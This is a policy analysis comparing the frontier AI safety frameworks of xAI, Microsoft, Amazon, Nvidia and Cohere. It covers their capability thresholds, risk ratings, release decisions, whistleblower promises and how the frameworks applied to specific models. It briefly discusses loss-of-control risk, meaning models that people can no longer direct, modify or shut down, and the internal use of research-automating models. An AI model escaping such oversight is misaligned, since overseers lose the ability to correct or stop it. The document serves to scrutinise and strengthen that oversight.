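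No version identifies who makes the final decision on a release. The draft proposed a "risk owner" for each of three areas (weapons of mass destruction, cyber and loss of control), who would be responsible for reducing the risk. In December xAI also asked risk owners to audit periodically whether the company was following the framework, so they would be checking their own work. The June text mentions legal and compliance reviews and describes the release decision as an "overall judgment", without stating whose.

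Because the framework leaves so much to internal judgment, employees may be the only people who can notice a breach. In the first three versions, xAI promised them a way to report non-compliance anonymously, with protection from retaliation, and referred to whistleblower protections for staff who warn government agencies of imminent threats. In June xAI reduced this to the words "employee escalation" in a list of ways it may learn of incidents. Staff may still have legal protection, and xAI may have kept its internal channel, but the framework no longer commits the company to providing one.

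*Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns* (Mullick, 2026) reports a former employee's claim that xAI dismissed him for voicing concerns about Grok and wider AI risks. It was published on 11 June 2026, nineteen days before the new text, which drops the promise against retaliation, took effect. The allegation comes from one person, and there is no evidence that it influenced the revision. If it is true, xAI may have broken the promise while it was still in the framework.

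## What Microsoft's framework says and how the company applies it

Microsoft publishes its capability thresholds, which xAI's latest framework leaves out. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, Microsoft takes a model through six steps:

1. It screens the model on general benchmarks.
2. If the model looks advanced enough, it tests for dangerous capabilities.
3. It rates each danger low, medium, high or critical, before safeguards.
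4. It adds safeguards if any rating is high or critical.
5. It rates the model again, and every rating must now be low or medium.
6. Executive officers decide on the release.

Microsoft's procedure is one of the more complete among the wider signatories, but there is little public evidence that the company has taken any of its own models past the first step.

### Screening on general benchmarks

The screening, which Microsoft calls a "leading indicator assessment", covers six abilities: general reasoning, scientific and mathematical reasoning, reasoning over long texts, spatial understanding, autonomy with planning and tool use, and advanced software engineering. A model that is poor at all of these is unlikely to be much help with a pathogen or a cyberattack, so Microsoft can skip the expensive tests. Microsoft screens a model during and after pre-training (the first and largest phase of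 training), after the later training that turns it into a product, and before deployment. It repeats the screening at least every six months because fine-tuning and better tools can make an existing model more capable.

A benchmark qualifies for the screening only if the best models typically score below 70%. Once every leading model scores above 95%, the results no longer distinguish an exceptional model from an ordinary one. The benchmark must also measure an advanced general ability and contain enough questions to smooth out random variation in the answers.

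The 70% rule excludes most well-known benchmarks. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report from Microsoft AI, the division that builds the company's own MAI models, compares its new reasoning model with seven rivals on eight benchmarks for mathematics, science and coding. The top score was above 70% on seven of them. Only SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, would clearly have qualified, with a top score of 58.6%. Microsoft therefore has to replace its benchmarks often, which makes results hard to compare from year to year. The company does not name the benchmarks it uses.

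The 2026 text also no longer defines the "frontier capabilities" that send a model on to the second step, though it keeps the phrase. The 2025 version defined them as a significant jump beyond the best existing models in one of the six abilities, or better results than theirs in most of them. Under that definition, a model that only matched its rivals would not have received deeper testing, even if those rivals were already dangerous.

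General benchmarks can also miss a small model trained for hacking, which could be dangerous and still reason no better than average. Microsoft builds security models, and gen-ai.news' *Microsoft launches seven MAI models at Ignite 2026* (2026) lists one called MAI Cyber 2 Flash. The company intends to move the screening towards direct tests of dangerous capabilities as such tests improve. Microsoft writes in *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) that it applies some of its strictest measures to systems with the most significant cyber capabilities, but it doesn't specify whether these measures include the framework's tests.

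### Which models Microsoft screens

The 2025 framework covered any model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to pre-train, along with any that Microsoft was optimising for frontier capabilities or expected to have them. The 2026 framework covers models that fall under the frontier rules of applicable laws, such as the EU AI Act, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. This widens the scope in one way, because the EU law presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of Microsoft's old threshold. But Microsoft no longer promises to screen a model simply because its staff expect it to be unusually capable, which could have covered an efficient model trained below the legal limits.

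Microsoft also screens any model, its own or another company's, that it fine-tunes with more than a third of the computing power used to train the base model. This rule does not cover other developers' models that Microsoft only hosts.

MAI-Base-1, the base of MAI-Thinking-1, trained on 33.55 trillion tokens (fragments of text) and has 34.7 billion active parameters (the weights it uses for each token). A common estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter per token, which gives about 7 × 10^24 operations for MAI-Base-1. Fine-tuning it would count as substantial if it used more than a third of that, or about 2.3 × 10^24 operations.

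If Microsoft doesn't know how much compute was used to train another company's base model, it uses a default threshold of a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. This default is ten times stricter than the ordinary rule if the base model took 10^26 operations to train, and more than three times looser if it took only 3 × 10^24.

Few projects would reach either limit. Microsoft AI's "mid-training" of MAI-Base-1, a second phase that strengthened its science, mathematics and coding, used about 12% as many tokens as the main phase. A short training run on harmful examples can be enough to undo a model's refusal training, and it would use far fewer tokens. The one-third rule is therefore reasonable for identifying substantially more capable models, but it does not reliably show whether an existing model has become less safe. A separate rule partly covers this. If a model has already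 had a deeper assessment, Microsoft repeats the assessment after significant fine-tuning that might affect a dangerous capability.

### The deeper assessment and the four ratings

In the second step, testers try to bring out everything the model can do. They may fine-tune it, connect it to tools or run several copies together, and they are supposed to allow for the resources a real attacker would have. They record their assumptions and any doubts about their methods. Microsoft may also consider factors outside the model, such as social and institutional ones, that affect whether harm would follow.

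The ratings use the following thresholds, which Microsoft did not change in 2026.

| Rating | CBRN weapons | Cyberattacks | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Gives no answer, or only public information | Gathers public information but cannot meaningfully plan or execute an attack | Does a few basic tasks, including software tasks that take a person under an hour |
| Medium | Gives a PhD-level expert some help with a known threat | Helps a low-skilled person with simple phishing or spoofing by automating parts of the planning | Does software tasks worth a few hours of human work, but needs help with complex errors |
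| High | Gives meaningful uplift to an expert on a novel threat, or to someone with a scientific or technical education on a known one | Gives meaningful uplift to a low-to-medium-skilled person in highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Does a range of general tasks worth multiple days of human work and corrects complex errors, or does the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level |
| Critical | Gives meaningful uplift to an expert on a highly dangerous novel threat, or greatly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person on a known one | Gives a low-skilled person meaningful uplift in exploiting major vulnerabilities, or lets well-resourced experts use new strategies against hardened targets | Fully automates AI research and development at a fraction of the human cost |

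These descriptions are specific about the attacker and the attacker's goal, but much less specific about how much help is too much, since Microsoft puts no number on "meaningful" uplift. They also leave gaps between levels. For example, a model that can carry out an ordinary cyberattack from start to finish exceeds the medium description, which stops at planning, but the attack may not be disruptive enough to meet the high one.

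The scale also mixes ability with safeguards. A model that could explain nerve agents in detail but refuses every question about them fits the description of a low rating for CBRN weapons. That suits the second rating, which is meant to reflect safeguards, but could distort the first. Thorough testing should get round the refusals and correct for this. However, Microsoft also lets "potential system-level mitigations" inform the first rating, so a model might avoid a high rating because of safeguards that the company has not yet built.

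#### Autonomy and the 27-hour task

Autonomy is the only danger for which Microsoft gives human working times, so it is the easiest to compare with outside evidence. In November 2026, METR reported that public models could complete tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours, with a 50% success rate. That is almost three and a half eight-hour working days, which is long enough for Microsoft's high level.

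Besides task length, the high level requires a range of general tasks and the ability to correct complex errors, while METR's tasks are mostly about software and have answers that a program can check. Microsoft also does not specify how often a model must succeed. If it required success nine times in ten, the tasks would be much shorter than 27 hours. However, a model can also reach the high level through expert-level coding, and METR found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. On balance, the best public models have probably reached the high level.

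These are other companies' models, and MAI-Thinking-1 was well behind the leaders on long computer tasks when it came out. But the comparison shows how quickly the scale has become outdated. In March 2025, a month after Microsoft first published the thresholds, METR put the leading time at about an hour, which was the top of the low level.

### Safeguards, the second rating and the promise to pause

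A model rated high for any danger must have security that would stop most criminal groups and insiders from stealing its weights. Microsoft encrypts the weights, limits who can access them and has testers try to steal them. It does not yet have a finished standard for models rated critical. It writes that the requirements "will likely include" tamper-resistant workstations and limits on how fast data can leave the network, and that security practices for such models need more work.

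The other safeguards are refusing harmful requests, monitoring for abuse, releasing to trusted users first, and giving customers documentation. Microsoft then rates the model again. If it finds a risk that it "cannot sufficiently mitigate", it promises to pause development and deployment until safeguards improve. It repeats the promise in its submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a voluntary international scheme for AI developers.

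This is a strong promise by the standards of the wider signatories. In its December 2025 comparison, METR found conditions for halting both deployment and development in six of the twelve frameworks: those of the three leading labs, Meta, Abu Dhabi's G42 and Microsoft. The word "sufficiently" weakens Microsoft's promise because it leaves the judgement to the company, although the requirement to get back to medium risk partly defines what counts as sufficient.

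The requirement could become awkward for autonomy. Refusals and filters can keep a model's knowledge of pathogens from users, but customers buy coding agents because they can work for a long time without help. If a future Microsoft model reached the high level for autonomy, the company would have to limit a capability that customers want, withhold the model, argue that access controls and monitoring reduce the rating to medium, or rewrite the threshold. The framework gives no example of a safeguard that would lower an autonomy rating.

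### What changed in February 2026

Microsoft added harmful manipulation and loss of control to the risks its framework covers. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Neither risk has thresholds, and Microsoft writes that it is still researching how to test for them and how to set "appropriate risk acceptance criteria".

Tests for loss of control are immature, but naming the danger is still better than leaving it out. Without thresholds, though, the framework does not define a high or critical model for this risk, so there is no first rating for the second to lower. Microsoft could still pause under its general promise to do so, but outsiders could not tell when it should. The Seoul signatories said their thresholds ought to make that judgment possible. Microsoft set no date for finishing the thresholds.

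The revision weakened the rule on repeating the deeper assessment. In 2025, Microsoft promised to repeat it at least every six months. The company now does so only after a material change to a deployed model's risk, such as when customers become able to fine-tune the model. The six-month screening continues, so Microsoft should notice if a model's general abilities improve, but it could miss a new way of getting dangerous answers from a model whose benchmark scores have not changed.

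Microsoft now also describes how it identifies the ways a catastrophe could happen before choosing tests. Internal experts who aren't on the development team now decide when to bring in external evaluators, and the company promises to investigate serious incidents and report them to regulators as appropriate.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) says the revision increased transparency without "shifts in operational policy". This seems to conflict with the framework's own change log, which lists changes to its scope and to how often Microsoft repeats the deeper assessment. Microsoft's practice may already have differed from the first version, or no model may have reached the deeper assessment, so that dropping the repeat changed nothing in practice.

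### The wider responsible AI programme

The framework is a small part of a much larger programme. The programme's main rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, dates from 2019 and applies to everything Microsoft builds with AI. Microsoft rebuilt the Standard over the past year, and the new version has separate chapters for developing AI and for deploying other companies' applications. Some requirements always apply, and others apply only to particular cases, such as agents, emotionally sensitive conversations or frontier models. Teams working on a frontier model are supposed to reach the framework's requirements by following the Standard.

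The Office of Responsible AI works with product teams to review "sensitive uses". A product qualifies if its use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and schedule meetings, went through this review because it acts on a user's behalf. The team added a rule that Cowork must get the user's permission before it sends or changes anything.

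Microsoft reports more than 450 such reviews between July 2025 and June 2026, and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, jointly lead a Responsible AI Council, which provides senior oversight and meets quarterly. The programme's leaders also report regularly to a committee of the board.

This gives the framework trained reviewers, a permanent in-house red team, incident procedures and a way to make product teams follow rules, all of which a small developer would struggle to provide. Microsoft also promises staff anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation, a promise that xAI removed from its framework in June. The programme also covers the many models that are not capable enough to fall under the framework.

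But the programme is mostly about how people will use a product. A general-purpose model could pass a review for discrimination or psychological harm without anyone measuring how much it helps someone make a chemical weapon. The number of reviews is also weak evidence of rigour, because it does not show how often a review delayed or stopped a release.

### Which MAI models the framework has reached

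MAI-Thinking-1 is the best public test of how Microsoft applies the framework, and its documents show no sign of a deeper assessment. Microsoft AI's June 2026 technical report describes extensive attempts to make the model misbehave, including in CBRN conversations, but puts structured tests of dangerous capabilities and uplift "out of scope for this release". Neither Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* nor its launch page, *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026), includes a risk rating. The company updated the launch page in August, when it opened the model to the public as a preview.

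This was not necessarily a breach. By the estimate above, the base model took about 7 × 10^24 operations, below the EU's threshold of 10^25. The total would exceed that threshold only if reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that followed, added more than 40%. MAI-Thinking-1 may therefore have been outside the framework. Or Microsoft may have screened it and found nothing exceptional, since the company acknowledges in the technical report that the model "does not lead the field". Microsoft promises to publish a model's risk classification, so the absence of one suggests that it never rated this model.

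Skipping the expensive tests is defensible for a mid-sized model that trails its rivals, but Microsoft should have published its reason. One paragraph giving the training compute and the screening result would have shown that the framework had worked as intended. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether the model passed the screening or Microsoft never screened it.

Microsoft reviewed its image generators, MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2, mainly for violence, nudity and child safety, which are the obvious risks of such models and have little to do with the framework.

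The next base model is much more likely to be in scope. *Microsoft's AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI's* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Microsoft's AI chief told staff a new model outperformed OpenAI's with a quarter of the computing power. *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), reports that this model, MAI-Base-2, has 80 billion active parameters and has finished pre-training. A model of that size would cross the EU's compute threshold after about 21 trillion tokens, and its predecessor was trained on more than 33 trillion. If the model performs as well as Microsoft claims, it would be difficult to argue that it lacks frontier capabilities, and a product built on it should come with published ratings.

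### Executives as judges of their own company

The executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. They receive both sets of ratings and a recommendation, which must show that the risk has been reduced to low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the safeguards and documentation allow a secure release. All three conditions must hold, so large benefits cannot justify a release when the risk is rated high. This is stricter than xAI's 2025 texts, which allowed such an exception.

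These executives work for a company that profits from the release. Microsoft is trying to rely less on OpenAI, and delaying its own best model would be expensive. The framework does not name the officers, but if they include Scott, who is also executive vice president of AI, one of the people judging the models has a strong interest in their success. The thresholds are loose enough that an executive under pressure can call an uplift "some assistance" (medium) when a more cautious person would call it "meaningful" (high).

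Microsoft's framework is subject to internal audit and board oversight. For outside testing, Microsoft worked over the past year with ten firms that specialise in general AI risks, and with eight firms and government institutes that have expertise in severe dangers such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It also has agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, two government bodies that test AI models.

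Internal auditors can catch carelessness by checking whether a team ran the tests, kept the records and got the right signatures. They are less likely to overrule an executive on whether an uplift was meaningful, and they answer to the same company. Outside testers are better placed to challenge that technical judgement, but Microsoft decides when to involve them and what they examine, and it does not promise to follow their advice. Outside firms tested MAI-Thinking-1 on matters such as automated attacks, cyber misuse and mental health, but they did not test for the dangerous capabilities that the framework is meant to assess.

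Someone in the company has to make the decision, which the Seoul commitments leave to companies. Microsoft at least assigns it to officers responsible for governance and requires a written case, whereas xAI does not identify who decides. Publishing the outside testers' findings alongside the ratings would answer much of the objection while leaving the decision with the executives.

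## What Amazon's framework says

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* sets one threshold for each of three dangers: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Microsoft gives a model one of four ratings for each danger, whereas Amazon decides only whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, Amazon will not release it publicly without adequate safeguards. This rule is easy to follow, but the thresholds for CBRN weapons and automated research are so high that a model could become far more dangerous without reaching them. The cyberattack threshold is considerably lower.

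The framework covers frontier models that Amazon develops, which leaves out other companies' models on its cloud platform, Bedrock. Amazon does not define "frontier" by computing power, benchmark scores or anything else. It described its Nova models as delivering "frontier intelligence" in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), but Stan (2026) reported in *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic* that the company's AI chief, Peter DeSantis, thought its models "haven't been at the frontier". Amazon did test Nova Premier under the framework, so it has not used the missing definition to avoid testing altogether.

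### How high the three thresholds are

A model reaches the CBRN threshold if its expert-level, interactive instruction would enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. The help must also go materially beyond what public research and existing tools offer. A model that helped a trained virologist make a pathogen more contagious would stay below the threshold, because the virologist is already an expert. A model would also stay below it if it helped non-experts produce a weapon but not deploy it, or if they succeeded only occasionally. The requirement that they succeed "reliably" is odd, because a weapon that works one time in five could still kill many people.

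Nobody can test this threshold directly, because that would mean asking novices to build and release a weapon. Amazon therefore promises tests that correlate with the thresholds as closely as possible, but it does not publish the scores that would count as crossing one. A cautious team could decide that strong results on laboratory questions are enough to cross the threshold, while a less cautious team could always object that the questions left out some of the steps.

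For cyberattacks, a model crosses Amazon's threshold if it gives a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of hacking, material uplift in finding new, high-value vulnerabilities and automating attacks on them. This is within reach of current models. OpenAI's Astra, which reached that company's Critical level for cybersecurity, would almost certainly qualify. The threshold's main gap is that it covers only new vulnerabilities. A model that let the same person attack thousands of hospitals through known flaws the hospitals had not yet fixed might not qualify, although it could do enormous damage.

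The research threshold is the highest. To meet it, a model has to make human researchers unnecessary, handling every step from the first experiments to the release of new frontier models that are themselves severely dangerous. Partial automation doesn't count, however much it speeds up the work. If AI did 90% of a laboratory's research almost instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their usual pace, the laboratory could do up to ten years of research in one. Tenfold is an upper limit because experiments also need computing power, but even a threefold speedup would be a major change.

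Amazon's thresholds describe what people could do by misusing a model. Even automated research is included mainly because it could speed up work on weapons and cyberattacks. The framework has no threshold for harmful manipulation or for a model that acts against its developer's wishes. Microsoft and xAI now cover both risks, but without published thresholds.

### What a single threshold can miss

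A hypothetical example shows how much can change below Amazon's CBRN threshold. In it, 100 chemistry graduates each try to make a known chemical weapon with help from four successive versions of a model. With only a search engine, one of them would succeed.

| Version | What the model can do | Graduates who succeed | Amazon's threshold | Microsoft's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Repeats public information | 1 | Not crossed | Low |
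| B | Gives PhD-level chemists some help | 3 | Not crossed | Medium |
| C | Guides a graduate through production | 30 | Probably not crossed | High |
| D | Guides an untrained person through production and release, usually successfully | 90 | Crossed | Critical |

Thirty times as many people succeed with version C as with version A. Amazon could still classify C as below the threshold, because a 30% success rate is not reliable in the ordinary sense and the model does not help with deployment. Microsoft would have to add safeguards to C and bring its rating down before release.

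However, most of the difference comes from where Microsoft sets its threshold for action, not from having four levels. Low and medium ratings both allow release, so the step from A to B changes little in practice. Amazon could get much of the same protection from one threshold set around version C.

The main advantage of extra levels is early warning. Under the Seoul commitments, companies agreed to check whether a model was close to a threshold as well as whether it had breached one. Amazon's framework has no warning level and requires no specific action when a model falls just short of a threshold. Amazon's testers may well notice when a model is getting close, though, and the company expects its network of expert testers to provide "early insights" into emerging dangers.

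Models below the thresholds also have safeguards. Those that Amazon describes as current practice include removing dangerous material from training data, training models to behave safely, and filtering prompts and answers. One sentence bars the public release of models "unless safeguards are applied", without mentioning thresholds. The rest of the text requires additional safeguards only when a model crosses a threshold, so this is probably loose drafting.

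### Testing the model, then the safeguards

Amazon tests models in two stages. A "maximal capability evaluation" is supposed to find the outer limits of what the model can do, and a "safeguards evaluation" then checks whether the protections are good enough. Because the two are separate, refusals should not hide what the model knows. By contrast, a very knowledgeable model could meet xAI's old limit on restricted questions simply by refusing to answer.

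For the first stage, Amazon plans to combine three methods, since it accepts that one test will rarely settle the matter:

- automated benchmarks, both public ones and private ones that it builds with experts
- attempts by specialists inside and outside the company to bring out dangerous behaviour
- uplift studies, in which one group does a task with the model and another does it with existing tools

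This combination is sensible because benchmarks are cheap to repeat but can miss practical skill, while uplift studies measure something closer to the danger but are slow and expensive. Amazon doesn't commit to using all three for every model. It also doesn't specify how hard testers must try, for example whether they have to fine-tune the model or give it hacking tools, both of which can greatly affect the result.

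Amazon tests models during training, before deployment, and before major updates that could make them meaningfully more capable. It does not test at fixed intervals, unlike Microsoft, which screens every six months. If outsiders found a way to get an existing Nova model to hack much better, Amazon would not have to retest the model until it planned such an update.

### What crossing a threshold triggers

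Once a model reaches a threshold, Amazon has to add safety measures, which stop users from drawing out the dangerous ability, and security measures, which stop people from stealing the weights or disabling the protections. It then tests the model again. If the risk is still too high, Amazon "will not deploy the model" until it has found and applied better safeguards.

This is a clear promise about release. Amazon does not put a number on adequate safeguards, but it gives the example of preventing malicious users from *reliably* eliciting the ability. The word "reliably", which also raises the CBRN threshold, makes the test for safeguards easier to pass. A filter that a determined attacker beats once in twenty attempts might pass, although for some kinds of information an attacker needs only one success.

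In the framework, Amazon does not promise to stop developing a model it cannot make safe. Paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments covers both development and deployment, so Amazon's text implements only the deployment half. Amazon's public position is much the same. It did not call for the industry to slow down, and Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who did not see "a choice between progress and safety" and wanted models released only when they were ready and safe.

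The framework also does not restrict how Amazon's own staff may use a model that has crossed a threshold. This gap is moderate for weapons and cyberattacks, since most of the danger there comes from giving many strangers access to the model, but it is serious for automated research. A company with a model that could replace its researchers would probably use it internally first, and that use could produce more dangerous models. Withholding the model from the public would do little to prevent this. The security measures would still require Amazon to protect the model from theft, but Amazon could immediately use it to develop a successor.

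### Who decides and what Amazon publishes

If a test result exceeds a threshold, the testing team reports it to the chief security officer, legal counsel and the senior vice president in charge of the team that built the model. Senior leadership then reviews the plan for safeguards and how Amazon will measure them, and approves the safeguards. It also considers the results of the safeguards evaluation when it decides whether to release the model.

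This is more specific than xAI's framework. At least two of the three recipients, the chief security officer and a lawyer, do not run the model's development. But the framework does not give either of them a veto, and "senior leadership" could mean almost any group of executives. The framework also has no role for the board or outside auditors, and no protected channel for employees who think the company is breaking its rules.

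The reporting duty starts only when a result exceeds the threshold. Amazon reviews other results during its normal launch process, which need not involve the same executives. The most important judgement may therefore be the testing team's conclusion that a model has not crossed a threshold. Because the thresholds are high and hard to measure, that conclusion depends a good deal on how the team interprets ambiguous results, and the framework does not require the team to be independent of the developers.

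Amazon promises to publish information about its safety and security tests each time it launches a frontier model, which gives outsiders some chance to check. xAI's June 2026 text has no such promise. Amazon doesn't specify how much detail it will give, so a short paragraph in a model card would satisfy the wording. For Nova Premier, it went much further and published a separate evaluation report.

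### The security appendix and the release of Ergo

The three threshold definitions total about 130 words, while an appendix on Amazon's security practices takes up the last three of the framework's eight pages. The appendix describes background checks, hardware keys for logging in, two-person approval for code changes, custom chips that shut out human operators, and decoy systems for attracting and studying hackers. Amazon also keeps data-centre entry records for at least ten years.

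Security on this scale is valuable, and a company like Magic could not easily match it. But nearly all of the appendix describes how Amazon protects its business in general, and only the final paragraph is about building AI. Amazon acknowledges that these practices are a baseline, and that it is still developing the more advanced security it would need for models at its thresholds. Unlike Microsoft and xAI, it does not specify which attackers that security should be able to stop.

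The emphasis on guarding weights also fits poorly with Amazon's latest model, Ergo, whose weights anyone can download. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*, reported in July that Amazon was retiring most of the Nova family to concentrate on one new frontier model. That model was probably Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December (Amazon, 2026). Amazon calls Ergo a "frontier open-weights model", so the framework should apply to it, and so should the promise to publish test information.

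The framework does not mention open weights. Several of its safeguards would not work once a model's weights are released, because Amazon can neither filter the use of downloaded copies nor recall them. The remaining safeguards are the choice of training data, the model's training to refuse, and the training that is supposed to stop customers from undoing those refusals. Ergo has 598 billion parameters, according to its Amazon download page. That makes it too large for an ordinary laptop, but its size is not much of an obstacle to a well-funded group.

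For an open model, the framework therefore depends almost entirely on the first stage of testing. If Ergo had crossed a threshold, it is hard to see which safeguards Amazon could have relied on. If the company followed its framework, it must have concluded that Ergo was below all three thresholds. That is very likely correct for automated research. On FrontierML, a machine-learning benchmark, Amazon reports a score of 24.5 for Ergo and 57.5 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and not even Opus 5.5 has replaced human researchers. Amazon also reports that Ergo scores slightly higher than Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, but Ergo's coding scores do not establish whether it is below the cyber threshold.

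Releasing Ergo could also make the CBRN and cyber thresholds harder for later models to reach, because Amazon measures uplift against publicly available tools. It gives internet search as an example and does not specify whether other AI models count. If they do, Ergo is now one of those tools, and its successor would have to offer materially more help than Ergo does to reach the thresholds.

### No known revision by December 2026

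Before it had a framework, Amazon described its safety practices in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an October policy statement that covered model evaluation, security, documentation and the reporting of vulnerabilities. Amazon published the framework in February 2025 and does not seem to have published a revised version since. The evidence for this is strongest up to November 2025, when Amazon's transparency report still linked to the February file. A later revision may have gone unnoticed.

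Amazon promised to review its framework yearly, with the first review due by February 2026. The company may have done this review and decided that no changes were necessary. It also promised to update the framework as needed after "significant technological developments", and moving from hosted models to open weights would seem to qualify. A new version would at least have to explain how Amazon judges safeguards that users can remove.

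## What Nvidia, Cohere and Magic wrote, and what other signatories offer instead

Nvidia, Cohere and Magic have published safety frameworks, but only Magic's contains a test score that could force the company to stop developing models. Nvidia's framework mainly determines who has to approve a model. Cohere focuses on likely harms from business uses of AI, such as biased hiring, and argues against organising safety work around catastrophes. Mistral, IBM and Inflection have no known public framework for severe risks.

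### How Nvidia scores a model

*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) sets out Nvidia's framework, which applies from August 2025. METR had already listed it by March, so August may mark a delayed start or an unannounced revision. The framework adapts a process that Nvidia uses for all its AI products, including simple image recognition. Nvidia scores each model from 1 to 5 on intended use, capabilities and autonomy. The highest of the three is the model risk (MR) score.

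| Score | Intended use | Capabilities | Autonomy | What Nvidia requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR1 | Retail, entertainment | Object detection, translation | Only responds to requests | Engineers document test results |
| MR2 | Finance, education | Text generation, speech synthesis | Agent with predictable behaviour | Same as MR1 |
| MR3 | Healthcare, transport, politics | Molecule discovery, image manipulation | Agent with less predictable behaviour | Engineers also document safeguards, with periodic reviews |
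| MR4 | Defence and security | Biometric identification, many distinct abilities | Autonomous agent with human oversight | Detailed assessment; a business unit leader approves |
| MR5 | None listed | Many undefined abilities | Autonomous agent that needs no user approval | Detailed assessment; an independent committee approves |

Nvidia rates a model by its highest score, so a translation model it builds for an army is MR4, although translation alone is MR1. A frontier model is MR5 because nobody can list everything it might do. The only example Nvidia gives of an "independent" committee is its own AI ethics committee. Nvidia can also lower a model from MR5 to MR4 by testing it under defined conditions and technically preventing its use outside them. This makes sense for a model restricted to one hospital system, but it moves the decision from a committee to an executive who may be responsible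 for the product's sales.

No MR score bars a release. A higher score only brings more scrutiny.

#### A worked example

In the detailed assessment, Nvidia gives each hazard a score between 1 and 64:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency ranges from 1 to 4, and each of the other factors is 0.5, 1 or 2. A high number for detectability or predictability means the hazard is hard to detect or predict.

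Nvidia gives the example of a model that can spread disinformation. Its score falls from 49 to 5 after three safeguards. Nvidia does not give the values of the individual factors, and no combination of values produces 49. The closest possible score is 48, and the following values would fit the rest of the example.

| Factor | Before | After | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 4 | 1 | Blocking harmful prompts |
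| Duration | 2 | 2 | None |
| Speed of onset | 2 | 0.5 | Limiting the number of requests |
| Detectability | 2 | 1 | Hidden watermark |
| Predictability | 1 | 1 | None |
| **Risk** | **4 × 4 × 3 = 48** | **1 × 2.5 × 2 = 5** | |

Most of the reduction comes from the prompt filter. If the filter lowered the frequency only from 4 to 3, the final score would be 15. If Nvidia let people download the model, they could run it without the filter or the request limit, which would raise the score back to at least 32. Nvidia acknowledges that it has fewer ways to reduce the risks of downloadable models.

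More seriously, the formula ignores how many people a hazard would harm. If Nvidia judged it very unlikely that a model would help someone start a pandemic, that hazard could score at most 16 (1 × 4 × 4). A chatbot that often insults its users could score 25 if the insults are sudden and random but brief and easy to detect (4 × 2.5 × 2.5). This ranking matters because Nvidia wants engineers to use the scores to compare risks and make trade-offs.

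Nvidia partly corrects for this by promising to test frontier models against "extreme but plausible scenarios". It lists four hazards for these models (cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, manipulation and large-scale discrimination) but doesn't set a capability threshold for any of the four. Some of the proposed tests are only ideas, such as adapting a chemistry benchmark to find out whether a model can design toxic compounds.

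Nvidia's framework mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" and risk teams with authority to intervene in product launches. As a last resort, Nvidia may consider withdrawing or deleting a model. But the framework does not specify a result that would require any of these steps.

### Whether the framework reached Nemotron 3 Ultra

Nvidia wrote in the framework that it had no frontier models under development. On 4 June 2026 it released Nemotron 3 Ultra, which Nvidia (2026) describes as "frontier-scale" in the model card. According to the card, Nvidia developed the model between December 2025 and April 2026, so the release does not contradict the earlier statement. Nvidia does not seem to have revised the framework for the release.

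It is unclear whether the existing text covers Nemotron 3 Ultra, because Nvidia's definition of a frontier model and its scoring criteria lead to different answers. Nvidia defines a frontier model as one that exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced existing models, while the Seoul definition also includes models that match them. Nemotron 3 Ultra does neither. Its model card compares it with six other models, all open-weight models from Chinese developers, and it leads on only two of more than thirty results.

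However, the model looks like MR5 under the scoring criteria. Nvidia describes it as a general-purpose model for agents, chatbots and other applications, which fits "wide-variety of undefined capabilities" better than any lower category. At MR5, it would have needed a detailed assessment and a committee's approval. Nvidia could hardly have lowered the score by restricting the model's use, because anyone can download the weights and build almost anything with them.

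The card gives no MR score, no hazard scores and no results from CBRN or cyberattack tests, although Nvidia wrote in the framework that model cards hold all relevant data from its risk evaluation. Nvidia did some safety work, since the card lists training data on malicious code and on attacks that hide instructions in documents. Separate subcards on safety, bias and privacy may contain more. Nvidia also recommends the framework's method of pairing each design stage with a testing stage, but mainly to developers who build on the model. None of this shows whether a committee approved the release.

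The case for light treatment is fairly good. With 55 billion active parameters and about 20 trillion training tokens, the model took roughly 6.6 × 10^24 operations to pre-train, about two thirds of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Comparable models were already available to download, so this one probably added little danger. But Nvidia should have made that argument in public. Publishing the MR score with a short explanation would have been enough.

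### Cohere's case for likely harms

Cohere announced its framework on 11 February 2025, the day after the French summit opened. Cohere (2025) wrote in the announcement that it was "not focused on speculative risks" and wanted to address the practical problems that businesses and governments already have with AI. Cohere (2025) supports this focus in the framework with one argument about context and another about evidence.

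Cohere argues that context matters because businesses use its models in controlled settings, where they know who the users are and restrict what staff may do with company systems. It therefore rates each harm by its likelihood and severity in a particular business use.

| Harm | Cohere's example | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Summarising CVs for a hiring manager | High | High |
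| Insecure code | Writing code for a company's developers | Medium to high | Medium to high |
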